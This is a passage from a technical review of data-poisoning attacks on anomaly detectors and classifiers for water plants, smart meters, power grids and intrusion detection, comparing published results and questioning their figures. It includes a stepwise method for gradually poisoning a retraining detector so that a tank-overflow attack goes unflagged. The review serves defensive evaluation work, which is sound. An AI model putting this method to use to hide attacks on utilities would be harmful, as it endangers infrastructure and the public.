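Utilities usually have years of normal readings but few labelled attacks, so many can't train a classifier on both classes. They can instead use a normal-only detector, which learns only from records the utility believes are normal. It scores how unusual each new record is and raises an alarm if the score passes a threshold.

A detector trained only on normal records is easier to poison than a classifier. A classifier usually learns to label an attack as normal only if wrong labels outnumber correct ones among similar records. The detector's training set has no correctly labelled attacks to offset those stored as normal. Attacks can be stored this way because nobody noticed them or because someone exported the archive without marking the attack period.

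### One stored attack

The simplest normal-only detector scores a record by its distance to the nearest training record. Suppose the pump utility scales tank level and inflow from 0 to 1 and has three normal records, at (0.50, 0.40), (0.55, 0.42) and (0.52, 0.36). The detector raises an alarm if the distance is above 0.15. An intruder then makes the level gauge read low, so the controller keeps filling the tank until it overflows. This produces a record at (0.20, 0.80), which the utility stores as normal.

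| Test record | Level | Inflow | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same attack again | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Similar attack | 0.24 | 0.83 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| Another similar attack | 0.20 | 0.74 | 0.45 | 0.06 |
| False high level | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.46 | 0.46 |

One attack record stored as normal hides every later attack within 0.15 of it. It doesn't hide the last attack, which makes the gauge report too high a level. It also causes no new false alarms, because adding a training record can't increase the distance from a reading to its nearest training record. Operators therefore get no sign that anything has changed.

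Many detectors use the distance to the fifth-nearest record so that a single odd record makes no difference. An attacker then needs five similar records, but an attack produces those in five seconds at one reading per second.

### Eleven detectors on one water plant

Secure Water Treatment (SWaT) is a small water treatment plant that the Singapore University of Technology and Design built for research. Its public dataset has one reading per second for seven days of normal operation and four days with 36 attacks (Kravchik, Demetrio and colleagues, 2022, *Practical Evaluation of Poisoning Attacks on Online Anomaly Detectors*). The broadest test of contaminated training data from this plant is *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems* (Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues, 2026), which compared eleven detectors designed to train only on normal data.

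They used 449,919 records with 44 columns, and 54,621 of the records (12.14%) came from attacks. For all but one detector, they randomly assigned 70% of the records to training, 15% to validation and 15% to testing. The clean training set contained only the normal records from the training part, about 276,700.

Ozbek and colleagues contaminated this set in three ways. Random injection adds randomly chosen attack records and treats them as normal. Similarity-targeted injection adds the attack records closest to the average normal record. Feature noise alters some of the existing normal records by random amounts, typically 15% of a column's standard deviation. The budgets were 1% (about 2,770 records), 3%, 5% and 10% of the clean training set.

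They ran every combination with three random seeds, which gave 396 contaminated runs and 33 clean ones. The table shows averages over the seeds. The last column is calculated from the published figures.

| Detector | What the score measures | Clean F1 | Attacks missed, clean (%) | Largest fall in F1 | Lowest F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM autoencoder | Error in reconstructing 30 consecutive records | 0.881 | 20.3 | 0.442 | 0.439 |
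| Local outlier factor | Density around the record compared with density around its 20 nearest neighbours | 0.876 | 13.7 | 0.660 | 0.216 |
| Angle-based detector | Variation in the angles to its 10 nearest neighbours | 0.874 | 20.1 | 0.674 | 0.200 |
| Autoencoder | Error in reconstructing one record | 0.867 | 20.3 | 0.302 | 0.565 |
| Nearest neighbours | Distance to the fifth-nearest training record | 0.848 | 22.6 | 0.648 | 0.200 |
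| One-class support vector machine | Position relative to a boundary around the training records | 0.814 | 29.2 | 0.068 | 0.746 |
| Principal component analysis (PCA) | Error after reducing the record to the main directions of variation | 0.813 | 30.8 | 0.045 | 0.768 |
| Histogram detector | How rare the value in each column is | 0.771 | 34.3 | 0.007 | 0.764 |
| Cluster-based detector | Distance to a cluster, and the cluster's size | 0.754 | 38.7 | 0.182 | 0.572 |
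| Isolation forest | How few random splits separate the record from others | 0.733 | 41.6 | 0.000 | 0.733 |
| Minimum covariance determinant | Distance from a centre calculated without outlying records | 0.726 | 32.1 | 0.126 | 0.600 |

Most of the detectors that performed best on clean data performed worst on contaminated data. A random injection of only 1% reduced F1 from 0.876 to 0.398 for the local outlier factor, from 0.848 to 0.335 for nearest neighbours, from 0.874 to 0.305 for the angle-based detector and from 0.881 to 0.440 for the LSTM autoencoder. The simpler autoencoder's F1 declined gradually and was lowest at 10%.

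In this test set, 12.14% of the records are attacks, so a detector that flagged every record would have an F1 of 0.217. The three detectors that rely on nearest neighbours did no better than that in their worst conditions.

When trained on clean data, the detectors that are stable under contamination miss more attacks than the others. PCA misses 31% of attack records, while the local outlier factor misses 14%. The isolation forest lost nothing to contamination, but it misses 42% even after clean training. Ozbek and colleagues recommend PCA and the support vector machine as a compromise, partly because they train quickly. PCA trained in 1.5 seconds, while nearest neighbours took 264 seconds.

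### Why a few stored attacks matter to some detectors

The three detectors that collapsed compare each record with only the 5 to 20 training records closest to it. To save computing time, Ozbek and colleagues trained them on random samples of 50,000 records. If they sampled after the injection, each sample contained about 495 attack records at a 1% budget, an average of 14 for each of the 36 attacks. That is often enough for all five nearest neighbours of an attack record to be attack records too. The local outlier factor fails similarly, because when an attack record's neighbours are also stored attacks, the density around all of them is about the same and the record looks ordinary.

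The stable detectors summarise the whole training set, so a small share of stored attacks has little influence. In PCA, their influence depends on how much variance they add. A pump that runs half the time has a variance of 0.25 in a column scaled from 0 to 1. If 1% of the records jump from 0 to 1 in a column that is otherwise constant, they add a variance of 0.01 × 0.99, or about 0.01. PCA kept the directions that together account for 90% of the variance, and a direction this weak is unlikely to be among them. PCA therefore still reconstructs attacks in that direction badly and gives them a high score.

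The isolation forest builds each tree from 256 random records, and a 1% poisoning budget puts only two or three attacks among them. Random splits still separate those attacks from the other records quickly. The result for the minimum covariance determinant is harder to explain, because it leaves out outlying training records by design, yet it lost more than PCA did.

Autoencoders compress a record and then try to reconstruct it. They train on all the records and are flexible enough to learn to reconstruct even a small group of attacks.

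The random split probably exaggerates the damage. The 36 attacks last 25 minutes on average if the dataset includes every second of them, so most stored attack records have near-copies in the test set. Ozbek and colleagues acknowledge that the split can separate neighbouring records, but they didn't try holding out whole attacks. Their results show how well attack records stored as normal hide a repeat of the same attack. A new kind of attack might still raise an alarm, as the false high level does in the small example.

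The LSTM autoencoder has a related problem, because some of its stored attack records are probably identical to records in its test set. Ozbek and colleagues kept its records in time order and tested it on the second half of the attack recording, but they took its stored attacks from the shuffled training part of the other split.

Similarity-targeted injection did less harm than random injection at low budgets. The attack records nearest the average may come from only a few of the 36 attacks, which would leave the others easy to detect. At a 10% budget, it severely damaged the neighbour-based detectors too, but it was hardly selective because that budget adds about 27,700 of the 38,200 available attack records (72%).

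Feature noise had almost no effect, but Ozbek and colleagues tested only one noise level, and random errors tend to cancel out. A gauge that always reads 10 centimetres too low would shift the records in one direction, so the result doesn't show that such a fault is harmless.

### Clean labels for the threshold

The stability of PCA depends partly on how Ozbek and colleagues set the threshold. After each training run, they chose the threshold with the best F1 on validation records that included correctly labelled attacks. The reported losses therefore mainly measure how much contamination mixed up the order of the scores.

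A utility without labelled attacks has to set the threshold another way, for example so that 0.5% of the training records score above it. Suppose 1% of those records are stored attacks, and the detector still scores every one of them higher than any normal record. The threshold then falls in the middle of the attacks' scores, and about half of similar attacks raise no alarm. PCA would be as exposed to this as any other detector, because the contaminated data shifts the threshold even when the detector ranks the records perfectly.

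Ozbek and colleagues did not design an attack against any particular detector. They cite a 2009 study in which poisoning distorted PCA-based detectors, so PCA's small loss here is weak evidence of how it would perform against an attacker who knows the utility uses it.

The detectors were also tuned unequally. The researchers tried 426 configurations of the autoencoder and 216 of the LSTM autoencoder, and chose the final ones partly for their F1 under a 10% similarity-targeted injection. Most of the other detectors used default settings. Despite this tuning, the LSTM autoencoder's F1 fell by half under random injection. All of the results come from one small plant.

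### Detectors that keep retraining

Ozbek and colleagues trained each detector once, on an archive that already contained the attacks. Many plants instead retrain, and they can use the existing detector as a filter, keeping only readings that raised no alarm for the next training set. On data like SWaT's, this filter would stop most attack records, but clean PCA misses 31% of them, and these would make up about 4% of the next training set. Real plants should have far fewer attacks than SWaT, so the share would normally be much smaller.

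An attacker can also deliberately get past the filter by changing a reading a little at a time. Kravchik and colleagues showed this with an autoencoder that reconstructs short sequences of readings and raises an alarm if the largest error among the signals stays above a threshold throughout a detection window. Their attacker knows the detector's design and settings and controls one sensor, which sends false readings to both the plant's controller and the detector.

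The simpler of their two methods starts with a normal signal and a planned attack, such as a level reading that will make a tank overflow. It then works as follows:

1. Move the false signal halfway towards the planned attack.
2. If this raises an alarm, try a smaller step.
3. If it doesn't, let the detector retrain on the false signal and continue from there.
4. Stop when the planned attack itself no longer raises an alarm.

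Suppose the attack requires a reading that is wrong by 0.5, on a scale where normal readings span 1, and the threshold is 0.2. If retraining moved the detector's prediction all the way to the latest false reading, the attacker could report an error of 0.2 in the first round and 0.3 in the second. The reading needed for the attack would then differ from the prediction by only 0.2 and pass. With a threshold of 0.1, the same attack would take four rounds. Real retraining moves the prediction only part of the way, so the attack usually takes more rounds.

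The second method uses gradients, calculated by reversing the training steps, to show how a change in the poisoned signal would affect the detector's error on the planned attack. It worked better than the simple method on artificial waves but no better overall on the water data. Kravchik and colleagues suggest that the simple method's larger steps suit real sensors, whose signals are less closely related to each other than the artificial waves are.

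Kravchik and colleagues tested seven SWaT attacks on tank-level sensors. When the detector took sequences of two readings as input, the simple method hid all seven attacks after 1 to 11 poisoned samples. With sequences of 30 readings, it hid six of them after 5 to 39 samples. The method also worked on two other water datasets, BATADAL and WADI, but failed on WADI with the longest sequences.

Time is the attacker's main constraint. Each poisoned sample covers at least one full cycle of the signal, and the next can get past the detector only after it has retrained on the previous one. At one retraining a month, 39 samples would take more than three years. Kravchik and colleagues note that in that time normal drift could undo the poisoning or an operator could notice it. Attacks that needed only one or two samples are a much greater threat.

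The attacker also has to know the type of detector. In 70 tests on artificial signals, poison designed for the autoencoder reduced a convolutional network's error on the attack but never hid the attack from it. The poison worked more often when only the training algorithm changed. Kravchik and colleagues say it still worked in 40% of cases with one alternative algorithm and 28% with another. However, their table lists only half as many cases as their text does in which the poison worked with the original algorithm. By the table's count, the rates are 81% and 56%.

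A real plant also reacts to false readings. Kravchik and colleagues studied this with the Tennessee Eastman simulator, a standard model of a chemical plant. When the poison changed a flow reading, the controllers adjusted the valves, which changed other signals and sometimes risked shutting the plant down too early. The researchers had to train two extra models, one to predict the plant's response and one to predict shutdowns. They then poisoned the detector with 4 to 11 samples for each of four attacks. Afterwards, three of the attacks raised no alarms. For the fourth, alarms fell from 349 to 7, and those 7 came just before the shutdown, too late to help.

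In the SWaT tests, the detector covered only the three or four signals most closely tied to the attacked sensor. A detector that covered more of the plant might be harder to poison, because the false reading would have to agree with more signals.

Kravchik and colleagues suggest three defences. The first is a lower threshold. Halving it from 0.2 to 0.1 made many attacks fail, and on SWaT it could go as low as 0.05 without causing false alarms. The second is to use longer sequences, though this lowered the average F1 from 0.846 to between 0.824 and 0.831. The third is to run two detectors with different sequence lengths and accept an alarm from either. On artificial signals, hiding an attack of size 0.5 took 8 samples against a detector with length 2, 5 against one with length 22, and 62 against both together. All three defences slow the attacker down, but a patient attacker can still move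 the signal in smaller steps, so they work best if someone also compares new training data with much older data.

### Electricity theft

A customer who tampers with a meter before the utility trains its theft detector poisons the training data without breaking into the utility's stored data. The utility labels the false readings honest because nobody has caught the theft. Takiddin, Ismail and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Electricity Theft Detection Against Data Poisoning Attacks in Smart Grids*, tested this on half-hourly readings from 3,000 Irish homes over 18 months. Each record holds one day's readings from one home.

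The Irish data contains no labelled thefts, so researchers simulated six kinds. Two lower all the readings, one by a constant fraction and the other by a varying fraction. A third sets the readings to zero for part of the day. The fourth replaces each reading with the daily average, and the fifth with a varying fraction of that average. The sixth reverses the order of the day's readings, so that high use appears to occur when electricity is cheap.

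Takiddin and colleagues tested two detectors trained only on normal records, one based on the ARIMA forecasting model and the other an autoencoder, and five classifiers trained on both honest and theft records. Some detectors were trained on data from all customers together, with 0%, 10%, 20% or 30% of the customers supplying poisoned data. Others were trained on a single customer's data, with the same percentages of that customer's records poisoned.

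Poisoning lowered the detection rate (recall) by up to 17%. Detectors trained on all customers did about 4% better than those trained on a single customer, probably because a detector trained only on a thief's records has no honest customers for comparison. The 4% is a rough guide, because the 30% refers to customers in one case and to a single customer's records in the other.

Their defence passes the data through an autoencoder, then a recurrent neural network that tracks patterns over time, and then a simple feedforward network that makes the final decision. It caught 95.2% of thefts with a false-alarm rate of 2.9%, and poisoning reduced its detection rate by only 1–3%. Under poisoning, it did up to 10% better than averaging the outputs of three separate networks.

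Even a false-alarm rate of 2.9% would be a problem in practice, because real theft is rare, while the test sets had about equal numbers of honest and theft records. If 100 of 10,000 daily records were thefts, the detector would catch about 95 of them and raise 287 false alarms, a precision of 25%.

The test may also have been too easy. For the classifiers, Takiddin and colleagues balanced the classes by creating artificial honest records from similar real ones before splitting the data into training and test sets. A test record could therefore be a blend of training records. The thefts in both sets also came from the same six formulas.

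Bhattacharjee, Islam and Abedzadeh attacked anomaly detectors for smart meters in *Robust Anomaly based Attack Detection in Smart Grids under Data Poisoning Attacks*. Agah and colleagues describe a 2022 study by Islam with the same title, in which poisoning either the meter readings or the residuals harmed the detector. The residuals record how far each sample lies from a safe margin, so a utility has to protect them as well as the readings.

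### False measurements on simulated grids

Largely the same team then studied grid measurements in *Robust Graph Autoencoder-Based Detection of False Data Injection Attacks Against Data Poisoning* (Takiddin, Ismail and colleagues, 2022). They simulated power grids with 14, 39 and 118 buses, the points where lines, generators and customers connect. For each size, they generated ten layouts and six months of power values at 15-minute intervals.

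The simulated attacks change measurements by up to 5%, shift them by part of their usual range, or replay older values. The researchers added some of these attacks to the training data as normal records, at rates of 10%, 20% and 30%. These rates are shares of the whole training set for the normal-only detectors, but only of the half labelled normal for the classifiers, so "30%" means 15% of a classifier's training set.

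Their defence is a normal-only detector called CR-GAE. It is an autoencoder that combines each bus's values with those of connected buses and with earlier values, then tries to reconstruct them. A false measurement at one bus should be hard to reconstruct if it doesn't fit the power flows around it.

The table shows the percentage of attacks caught and the false-alarm rate on the 14-bus grids. The detectors were trained on seven layouts and tested on others.

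| Detector | Caught, clean | Caught, 10% | Caught, 30% | False alarms, clean | False alarms, 10% | False alarms, 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARIMA | 61.3 | 54.5 | 34.9 | 46.4 | 53.0 | 71.9 |
| Support vector machine | 64.2 | 58.0 | 39.7 | 38.6 | 44.7 | 62.6 |
| Feedforward network | 68.9 | 64.3 | 49.8 | 31.2 | 35.8 | 50.2 |
| LSTM network | 74.4 | 70.0 | 56.1 | 24.9 | 29.1 | 42.6 |
| Convolutional network | 77.8 | 74.5 | 63.0 | 19.3 | 22.8 | 34.6 |
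| Sequential ensemble | 82.8 | 79.7 | 69.0 | 14.5 | 17.5 | 28.1 |
| Graph classifier | 89.7 | 87.4 | 79.5 | 7.9 | 10.3 | 18.5 |
| CR-GAE | 93.2 | 92.6 | 90.0 | 5.0 | 5.6 | 8.4 |

CR-GAE lost 3.2 points at the highest poisoning rate, while the other detectors lost between 10 and 26. On the 118-bus grids, its detection rate fell from 99.1% to 97.5% and its false-alarm rate rose from 0.3% to 2.2%. It did worse when it trained on only one layout, with its detection rate on the 14-bus grids falling from 86.3% to 82.6% and its false-alarm rate rising from 12.4% to 16.2%.

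The sequential ensemble in the table has the same basic design as the theft defence, which lost only 1–3% on the Irish data. In this test, the ensemble lost 13.8 points and its false-alarm rate nearly doubled. A defence that resists poisoning on household meter data may therefore fail on grid measurements, and CR-GAE has not yet been tested this way on other data.

Some of the published figures are hard to explain. Storing attacks as normal should make a detector raise fewer alarms, but false alarms rose by about as much as detection fell. For the normal-only detectors, this might be because their thresholds were set on validation data to balance the two kinds of error. That can't explain why ARIMA, at 30% poisoning, raised alarms on 72% of normal records and only 35% of attacks, which is worse than guessing. When trained on a single 14-bus layout, ARIMA was already worse than guessing before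 any poisoning, with 48.9% of attacks caught and 58.5% false alarms, so it is a weak point of comparison.

The accuracies don't fit the other figures either. Accuracy has to lie between the share of attacks caught and the share of normal records passed. For the clean CR-GAE on 14 buses, these shares are 93.2% and 95.0%, but the reported accuracy is 92.9%. The error is small and doesn't change the ranking of the detectors.

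It is also unclear why CR-GAE resists poisoning so well. It has no step that removes or discounts poisoned records, and an autoencoder that trains on 30% attacks should learn to reconstruct some of them. When attacks were tested separately, small random changes to the measurements lowered its detection rate by at most 0.5 points, while shifted values and replayed sequences lowered it by 3 to 6.5 points. Random changes have no pattern for the network to learn, which may explain this difference and why feature noise did so little in the SWaT tests. Takiddin and colleagues also generated poison with FGSM and two similar evasion methods, which lowered CR-GAE's detection rate by 2.8 to 3.5 points at 30% poisoning. These methods are designed to fool a model at test time, so poison designed to do the most damage through training could do more harm.

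## Why some model families lose more than others

In Ozbek and colleagues' tests on a water plant, detectors that compared each record with a few neighbours performed far worse once the training set contained attacks, while most detectors that summarised the whole set performed about as well as before. Classifiers trained on both classes differ in much the same way. The damage from one wrong record depends on how many other records influence the same prediction.

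Alparslan (2026), in *Targeted In-Context Poisoning of Tabular Foundation Models*, measured this with a simple attack. He took a row that a model classified correctly, added an exact copy with the wrong label to the training set, retrained the model and checked whether it now misclassified the original row. He repeated this for up to 50 rows in each of 30 public tables, with training sets of 432 to 2,400 rows. For the two tabular foundation models, TabICL and TabPFN, he put the copy into the context instead.

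The table shows the percentage of correct predictions that became wrong. The last column is for a power-grid dataset that, judging by its size, is probably Arzamasov's simulated grid.

| Model | 1 copy | 3 copies | 5 copies | Power grid, 1 copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 98.7 | 99 | 99 | 100 |
| CatBoost (boosted trees) | 52 | 93 | 99 | 59 |
| Logistic regression | 1.8 | 5 | 9 | 0 |
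| TabICL | 53 | 94 | 99 | 70 |
| TabPFN | 65 | 97 | 99 | 73 |

Adding copies with the correct label changed no correct prediction in the three conventional models, so the wrong label caused the errors. Logistic regression resisted poisoning best but was also the weakest model on clean data, with an average AUC of 0.885, compared with 0.922 for the forest and 0.930 for CatBoost.

### Linear models: a pull on a shared boundary

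Logistic regression draws one straight boundary using all the training rows. During training, each row pulls on the column weights with a force of

(y − p) × x

where y is 1 for a fault label and 0 for a normal one, p is the predicted probability of a fault and x is the row's readings. Suppose a real fault has p = 0.95. With its correct label, it pulls with 0.05 times its readings. With the label "normal", it pulls the other way with 0.95 times its readings, as hard as 19 correctly labelled faults like it.

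In a table of 40,000 rows, one wrong record shifts every prediction, but only slightly. In Alparslan's test, one copy changed the predicted probability of the true class by a median of 0.003. The danger comes from many wrong records that pull in the same direction, or from a few with extreme readings, because a record's influence grows with the size of its readings. Capping extreme readings before training limits the harm from such records.

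A linear support vector machine works similarly, and its parameter C limits each record's weight. Stronger regularisation (a smaller C) makes both models respond less to any one record, but also less to real patterns.

Much of the protection disappears when one class is rare. Alparslan's table of credit card transactions had only four records of the rare class in each training set, and five wrong copies changed 56% of logistic regression's correct predictions.

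### Nearest neighbours: a local vote

In a nearest-neighbour classifier, a wrong record can change a prediction only where it is among the k closest records and the vote is nearly tied, so scattered errors rarely decide the vote at low poison rates.

A larger k lowers the risk further but can make the classifier miss rare faults. With k = 15, a kind of fault with only seven training rows can never win the vote. Some engineers give closer neighbours more weight, but a record at distance zero then outweighs all the others, which removes the protection against exact copies.

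### Single trees: a split or a leaf

A wrong record can harm a decision tree in two places. Near the top, it can tip the choice between two almost equally good splits, which changes everything below it. At the bottom, an unrestricted tree memorises the wrong record, and any later row that lands in the same leaf gets the wrong answer.

Requiring at least 20 training rows per leaf mostly solves the second problem for isolated errors, because one wrong label among 20 only lowers the predicted probability from 1 to 0.95. But a fault type with eight training rows would then have to share a leaf with at least 12 other rows, and the tree might never predict it.

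### Random forests: an averaged vote

A random forest trains each tree on a different random draw of the rows and averages the trees' answers. The region a tree assigns to a wrong record therefore varies between trees. A test row near the wrong record falls inside that region in some trees and outside it in others, so the majority is usually right.

An exact copy of a training row, added with the wrong label, can make a random forest misclassify the original row. If a tree draws n rows with replacement from a table of n rows, it has about a 63% chance of including any given row. Alparslan's trees grew until each leaf held only one class, so a tree that drew the poisoned copy gave the original row the wrong label. In a forest of 100 trees, about 63 are then wrong, which is enough to decide the vote. The forest still classified the original row correctly after a single copy was added in only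 16 cases, and in all of them the training set also held a genuine duplicate with the correct label.

Adding more trees wouldn't help, because the share of trees that are wrong would only settle closer to 63%. Drawing fewer rows for each tree would help. If each tree draws s × n rows, it includes the poisoned copy with a probability of about 1 − exp(−s), which is below half when s is under 0.69. At s = 0.5 the probability is 39%, although two copies would bring it back to 63%. Larger leaves help a forest for the same reason they help a single tree.

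### Boosted trees: repeated correction of one error

In gradient boosting, a wrong label looks like an error that the earlier trees failed to fix, so each new tree can move the prediction further towards it. In XGBoost and similar programs, a leaf changes the log-odds by the learning rate times

Σ(y − p) / (Σp(1 − p) + λ)

where the sums cover the rows in the leaf and λ sets the strength of regularisation.

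Suppose a real fault with p = 0.95 is mislabeled "normal" and sits alone in a leaf. With λ = 0, the formula gives a leaf value of −0.95 / 0.0475 = −20. With λ = 3, it gives −0.31. If the learning rate is 0.1 and every tree isolates the record, the model starts to classify it as normal after five trees with λ = 0 and after about 120 with λ = 3.

Early stopping ends training when the error on separate validation records stops falling, which can keep a model from reaching those 120 trees. It fails if the validation set contains near-copies of the mislabeled training records with the same wrong labels, because learning those labels then lowers the validation error.

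In Alparslan's test, CatBoost ran with λ = 3, 1,000 trees and no early stopping. Each tree had at most 64 leaves, so the poisoned copy often shared a leaf with correct rows. This may be why CatBoost resisted about half the time. A single poisoned copy changed 10% of predictions on one table but 100% on three others. Two of those three had fewer than 460 training rows, and the third was the credit card table. All the conventional models ran at essentially their default settings, and Alparslan notes that stronger regularisation might have protected them better.

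### Neural networks: a shared boundary and memorisation

A neural network applies the same weights to every row, so a large number of wrong labels biased in one direction can shift predictions widely, as in logistic regression. A large network can also memorise isolated errors, as a deep tree does.

Networks usually learn patterns common to many rows before they learn the exceptions, so how many exceptions they memorise depends on the number of passes through the data as well as the size of the network. Early stopping, a smaller network and weight decay (a penalty on large weights) all limit memorisation.

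### Four models on data from connected devices

In a study from April 2026, Wulnye, Agyemang and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness Analysis of Machine Learning Models for IoT Intrusion Detection*, compared a random forest, gradient boosting, logistic regression and a deep neural network. They used three public datasets on attacks against connected devices: CICIoT2023, Edge-IIoTset and N-BaIoT. Besides flipping labels, they poisoned the data in three ways:

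- Outlier injection added extreme or noisy values.
- Feature impersonation changed attack records to resemble normal traffic.
- Synthetic outliers were artificial records with abnormal values.

Label flipping did the most damage, lowering accuracy by up to 40%. Logistic regression and the neural network lost the most accuracy, while the forest and boosting models lost less, but still a noticeable amount. Outlier injection and feature impersonation mainly hurt logistic regression and the neural network on CICIoT2023. Synthetic outliers had milder effects, mostly on logistic regression.

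The size of these losses is hard to interpret. Wulnye and colleagues report no poison rates, repeated runs or error bars, and they show the poisoned results only in charts. They don't say whether the 40% loss is in percentage points or relative to the clean score. For logistic regression on CICIoT2023, which scored 83.88% on clean data, a loss of 40 points would leave 43.9% and a relative loss of 40% would leave 50.3%.

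They also don't say whether the test labels stayed correct. Wrong test labels could inflate the losses, but they probably don't explain the ranking, because they would make the most accurate models appear to lose the most.

A model can have high accuracy while failing on rare classes. On clean CICIoT2023 data, the forest had an accuracy of 99.29% but an F1 score of only 74.24%. This F1 is probably an unweighted average over the classes, since an average weighted by class size would usually be close to the accuracy. The dataset covers 33 types of attack plus normal traffic. A model that classified 25 of these 34 classes perfectly and missed the other nine would have an average F1 of 73.5%, and its accuracy could still exceed 99% if those nine classes were rare enough. If poisoning made the model miss one more class, containing 0.05% of the records, its F1 would fall by about 3 points but its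 accuracy by only 0.05 points.

Random label flips especially harm rare classes when there are many classes. The CICIoT2023 table has 1,048,575 records. If an attacker flipped 10% of the labels and spread them evenly over the other classes, each class would receive roughly 3,000 wrong records. For a class with 100 genuine records, about 97% of the records carrying its label would then be wrong. This would probably harm a linear model more than a forest.

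### Six models at poison rates of 5% to 25%

Paracha, Arshad and colleagues at Birmingham City University flipped labels at random in four security datasets for *Deep Behavioral Analysis of Machine Learning Algorithms Against Data Poisoning* (2024). Three of the datasets contain network traffic, and the fourth, BotDroid, describes 1,367 Android apps. The accuracies below, in percent, are for models trained on clean data and on data that was 10% poisoned.

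| Model | UNSW-NB15 | CIC-IDS-2017 | BotDroid | CTU-13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 99.90 → 83.58 | 99.95 → 85.08 | 97.78 → 88.08 | 99.76 → 83.38 |
| Random forest | 99.87 → 93.83 | 99.95 → 97.53 | 98.15 → 95.57 | 99.81 → 95.95 |
| Nearest neighbours | 81.17 → 79.09 | 99.45 → 96.96 | 96.92 → 94.84 | 97.55 → 94.86 |
| Support vector machine | 72.13 → 68.72 | 84.59 → 50.81 | 79.72 → 50.73 | 68.64 → 77.25 |
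| Perceptron | 34.97 → 75.15 | 70.75 → 43.88 | 97.29 → 86.24 | 70.09 → 57.71 |

In the headline result, the decision tree's accuracy on UNSW-NB15 fell by 15.04% at a poison rate of 15%, while its false-positive rate rose by 14.85%. These must be percentage points, because the clean tree's false-positive rate was 0.10%, and a relative rise of 14.85% would have brought it only to about 0.11%. The distinction hardly matters for accuracy, which started near 100%.

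However, the detailed results show more damage at 10% poison, with a loss of 16.32 points and a false-positive rate of 17.04%. More poison shouldn't have improved the tree's performance. Either single runs vary a lot or one set of figures is wrong. Paracha and colleagues report no repeated runs.

At a 10% poisoning rate, a tree that copied the label of the nearest training row would lose about 10 points. Worse splits may account for the rest of the loss. On a version of BotDroid reduced to three combined features, the same rate of poisoning lowered the importance of the tree's main feature from 0.90 to 0.61.

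The results for the other models are less reliable. The sixth model, naive Bayes, has the same scores as the support vector machine on every dataset, clean and poisoned, so one model's results are probably missing. Whichever model the scores belong to, it lost 34 points on CIC-IDS-2017 and 29 on BotDroid, although Paracha and colleagues describe both models as only minimally affected. The perceptron is a simple linear classifier, so its results are weak evidence about larger neural networks. On UNSW-NB15, the perceptron was worse than guessing before the attack and improved by 40 points afterward.

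The nearest-neighbour results are useful because it is easy to calculate how often wrong labels will win the vote. They suggest that the paper misstates its highest poison rate. The table compares the measured loss at "25%" poison, in percentage points, with the calculated loss for two rates of random wrong labels.

| Neighbours | Calculated, 25% wrong | Calculated, one third wrong | CIC-IDS-2017 | CTU-13 |
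|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 15.6 | 25.9 | 26.1 | 25.8 |
| 5 | 10.4 | 21.0 | 21.5 | 21.4 |
| 15 | 1.7 | 8.8 | 9.0 | 9.0 |

A poisoning rate of one third fits both datasets closely, but 25% fits neither. The calculation assumes that similar records share a class and that the flips are independent, so it can't prove that 25% is wrong. Still, it closely predicts the losses at 10% poison. Whichever rate is correct, using 15 neighbours instead of three cut the damage by about two thirds.

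### How robust are random forests?

Some evidence supports the common claim that forests resist poisoning. In *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, randomly flipping up to 20% of labels never lowered a forest's accuracy by more than 0.75 percentage points, while a linear support vector machine lost up to 6.6. Wulnye and colleagues also found forests more stable than linear models, and in the Birmingham results the forest always lost less than the single tree.

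But averaging handles random flips better than other kinds of corruption. The first of these experiments was especially easy for a forest, because it used images in ten classes and gave each flipped image a random wrong class. At a 20% flip rate, the correct label still made up 80% of the labels among similar images, and each wrong label made up about 2%. In a table with two classes, the single wrong label would make up 20%. The paper warns that its result doesn't show general robustness. The same forests also learned backdoors. With 5% of the training images poisoned, the trigger worked at least 99% of the time and accuracy on clean images didn't fall.

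Averaging across the trees in a random forest can't correct label flips chosen to form a local majority, because most trees then learn the same mistake. The flips chosen in Timber and *FortiNIDS* severely damaged forests, and in *FortiNIDS* the forest fared much worse than gradient boosting.

Even with random flips, the ranking of model families depends on the dataset. In Ramirez and colleagues' malware tests, the forest lost far more accuracy than logistic regression. In the Birmingham results at 10% poison, nearest neighbours lost less accuracy than the forest on three of the four datasets.

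Accuracy can also understate how much a forest loses. On UNSW-NB15, 10% poisoning lowered the forest's accuracy by 6 percentage points, but the share of attacks it missed rose from 0.02% to 9.45%. The published rates imply that attacks make up about 55% of the test records. If attacks made up 1%, the same loss of recall would lower accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points.

A forest is therefore a reasonable choice against scattered labelling mistakes, but the evidence doesn't justify relying on one against an attacker who can choose the records.

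### What a fair comparison would hold constant

To compare models under random corruption, researchers should train every model on the same poisoned rows and state the poison rate and its base. They should keep the test labels correct and exclude copies of training rows from the test set. They should also repeat the experiment with different random flips and report the spread, since the Birmingham study gives two accuracies, 94.86% and 96.52%, for what appears to be the same five-neighbour model on CTU-13 at 10% poison.

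The data must also be hard enough to classify that differences between the models show up. Using just one column that Nassiri and colleagues removed from N-BaIoT, a classifier could distinguish attacks from normal traffic with 98.9% accuracy, and each of seven columns they removed from CIC-IDS2017 gave more than 97% by itself. Wulnye and colleagues used N-BaIoT and Paracha and colleagues used CIC-IDS2017, but neither group reports checking for such columns.

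Comparing a forest that has pure leaves with a strongly regularised linear model tests the settings as much as the model families. Each model should get the same amount of tuning, using validation labels corrupted in the same way as the training labels, because a utility that doesn't know about the poison would have no clean labels to tune on.

When an attacker chooses the corruption, comparing models on the same poisoned rows is unfair, because poison designed against a linear model may do little to a forest. Researchers should instead design a separate attack for each model family, giving the attacker the same budget and knowledge each time.

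The results should include recall and precision for every class, and both the drop in score and the score after poisoning. On UNSW-NB15 at 10% poisoning, nearest neighbours lost 2 points and the forest lost 6, but the forest was still almost 15 points more accurate.

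## Finding and removing poisoned records

A sturdier model limits the effect of poisoned records but leaves them in the training table. Sanitisation removes or relabels suspect records before training. Koh and colleagues explain the intuition behind this: poison that looks like clean data shouldn't change the model much, so harmful records should stand out. Attackers have found several ways to get around sanitisation.

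### The arithmetic of a filter

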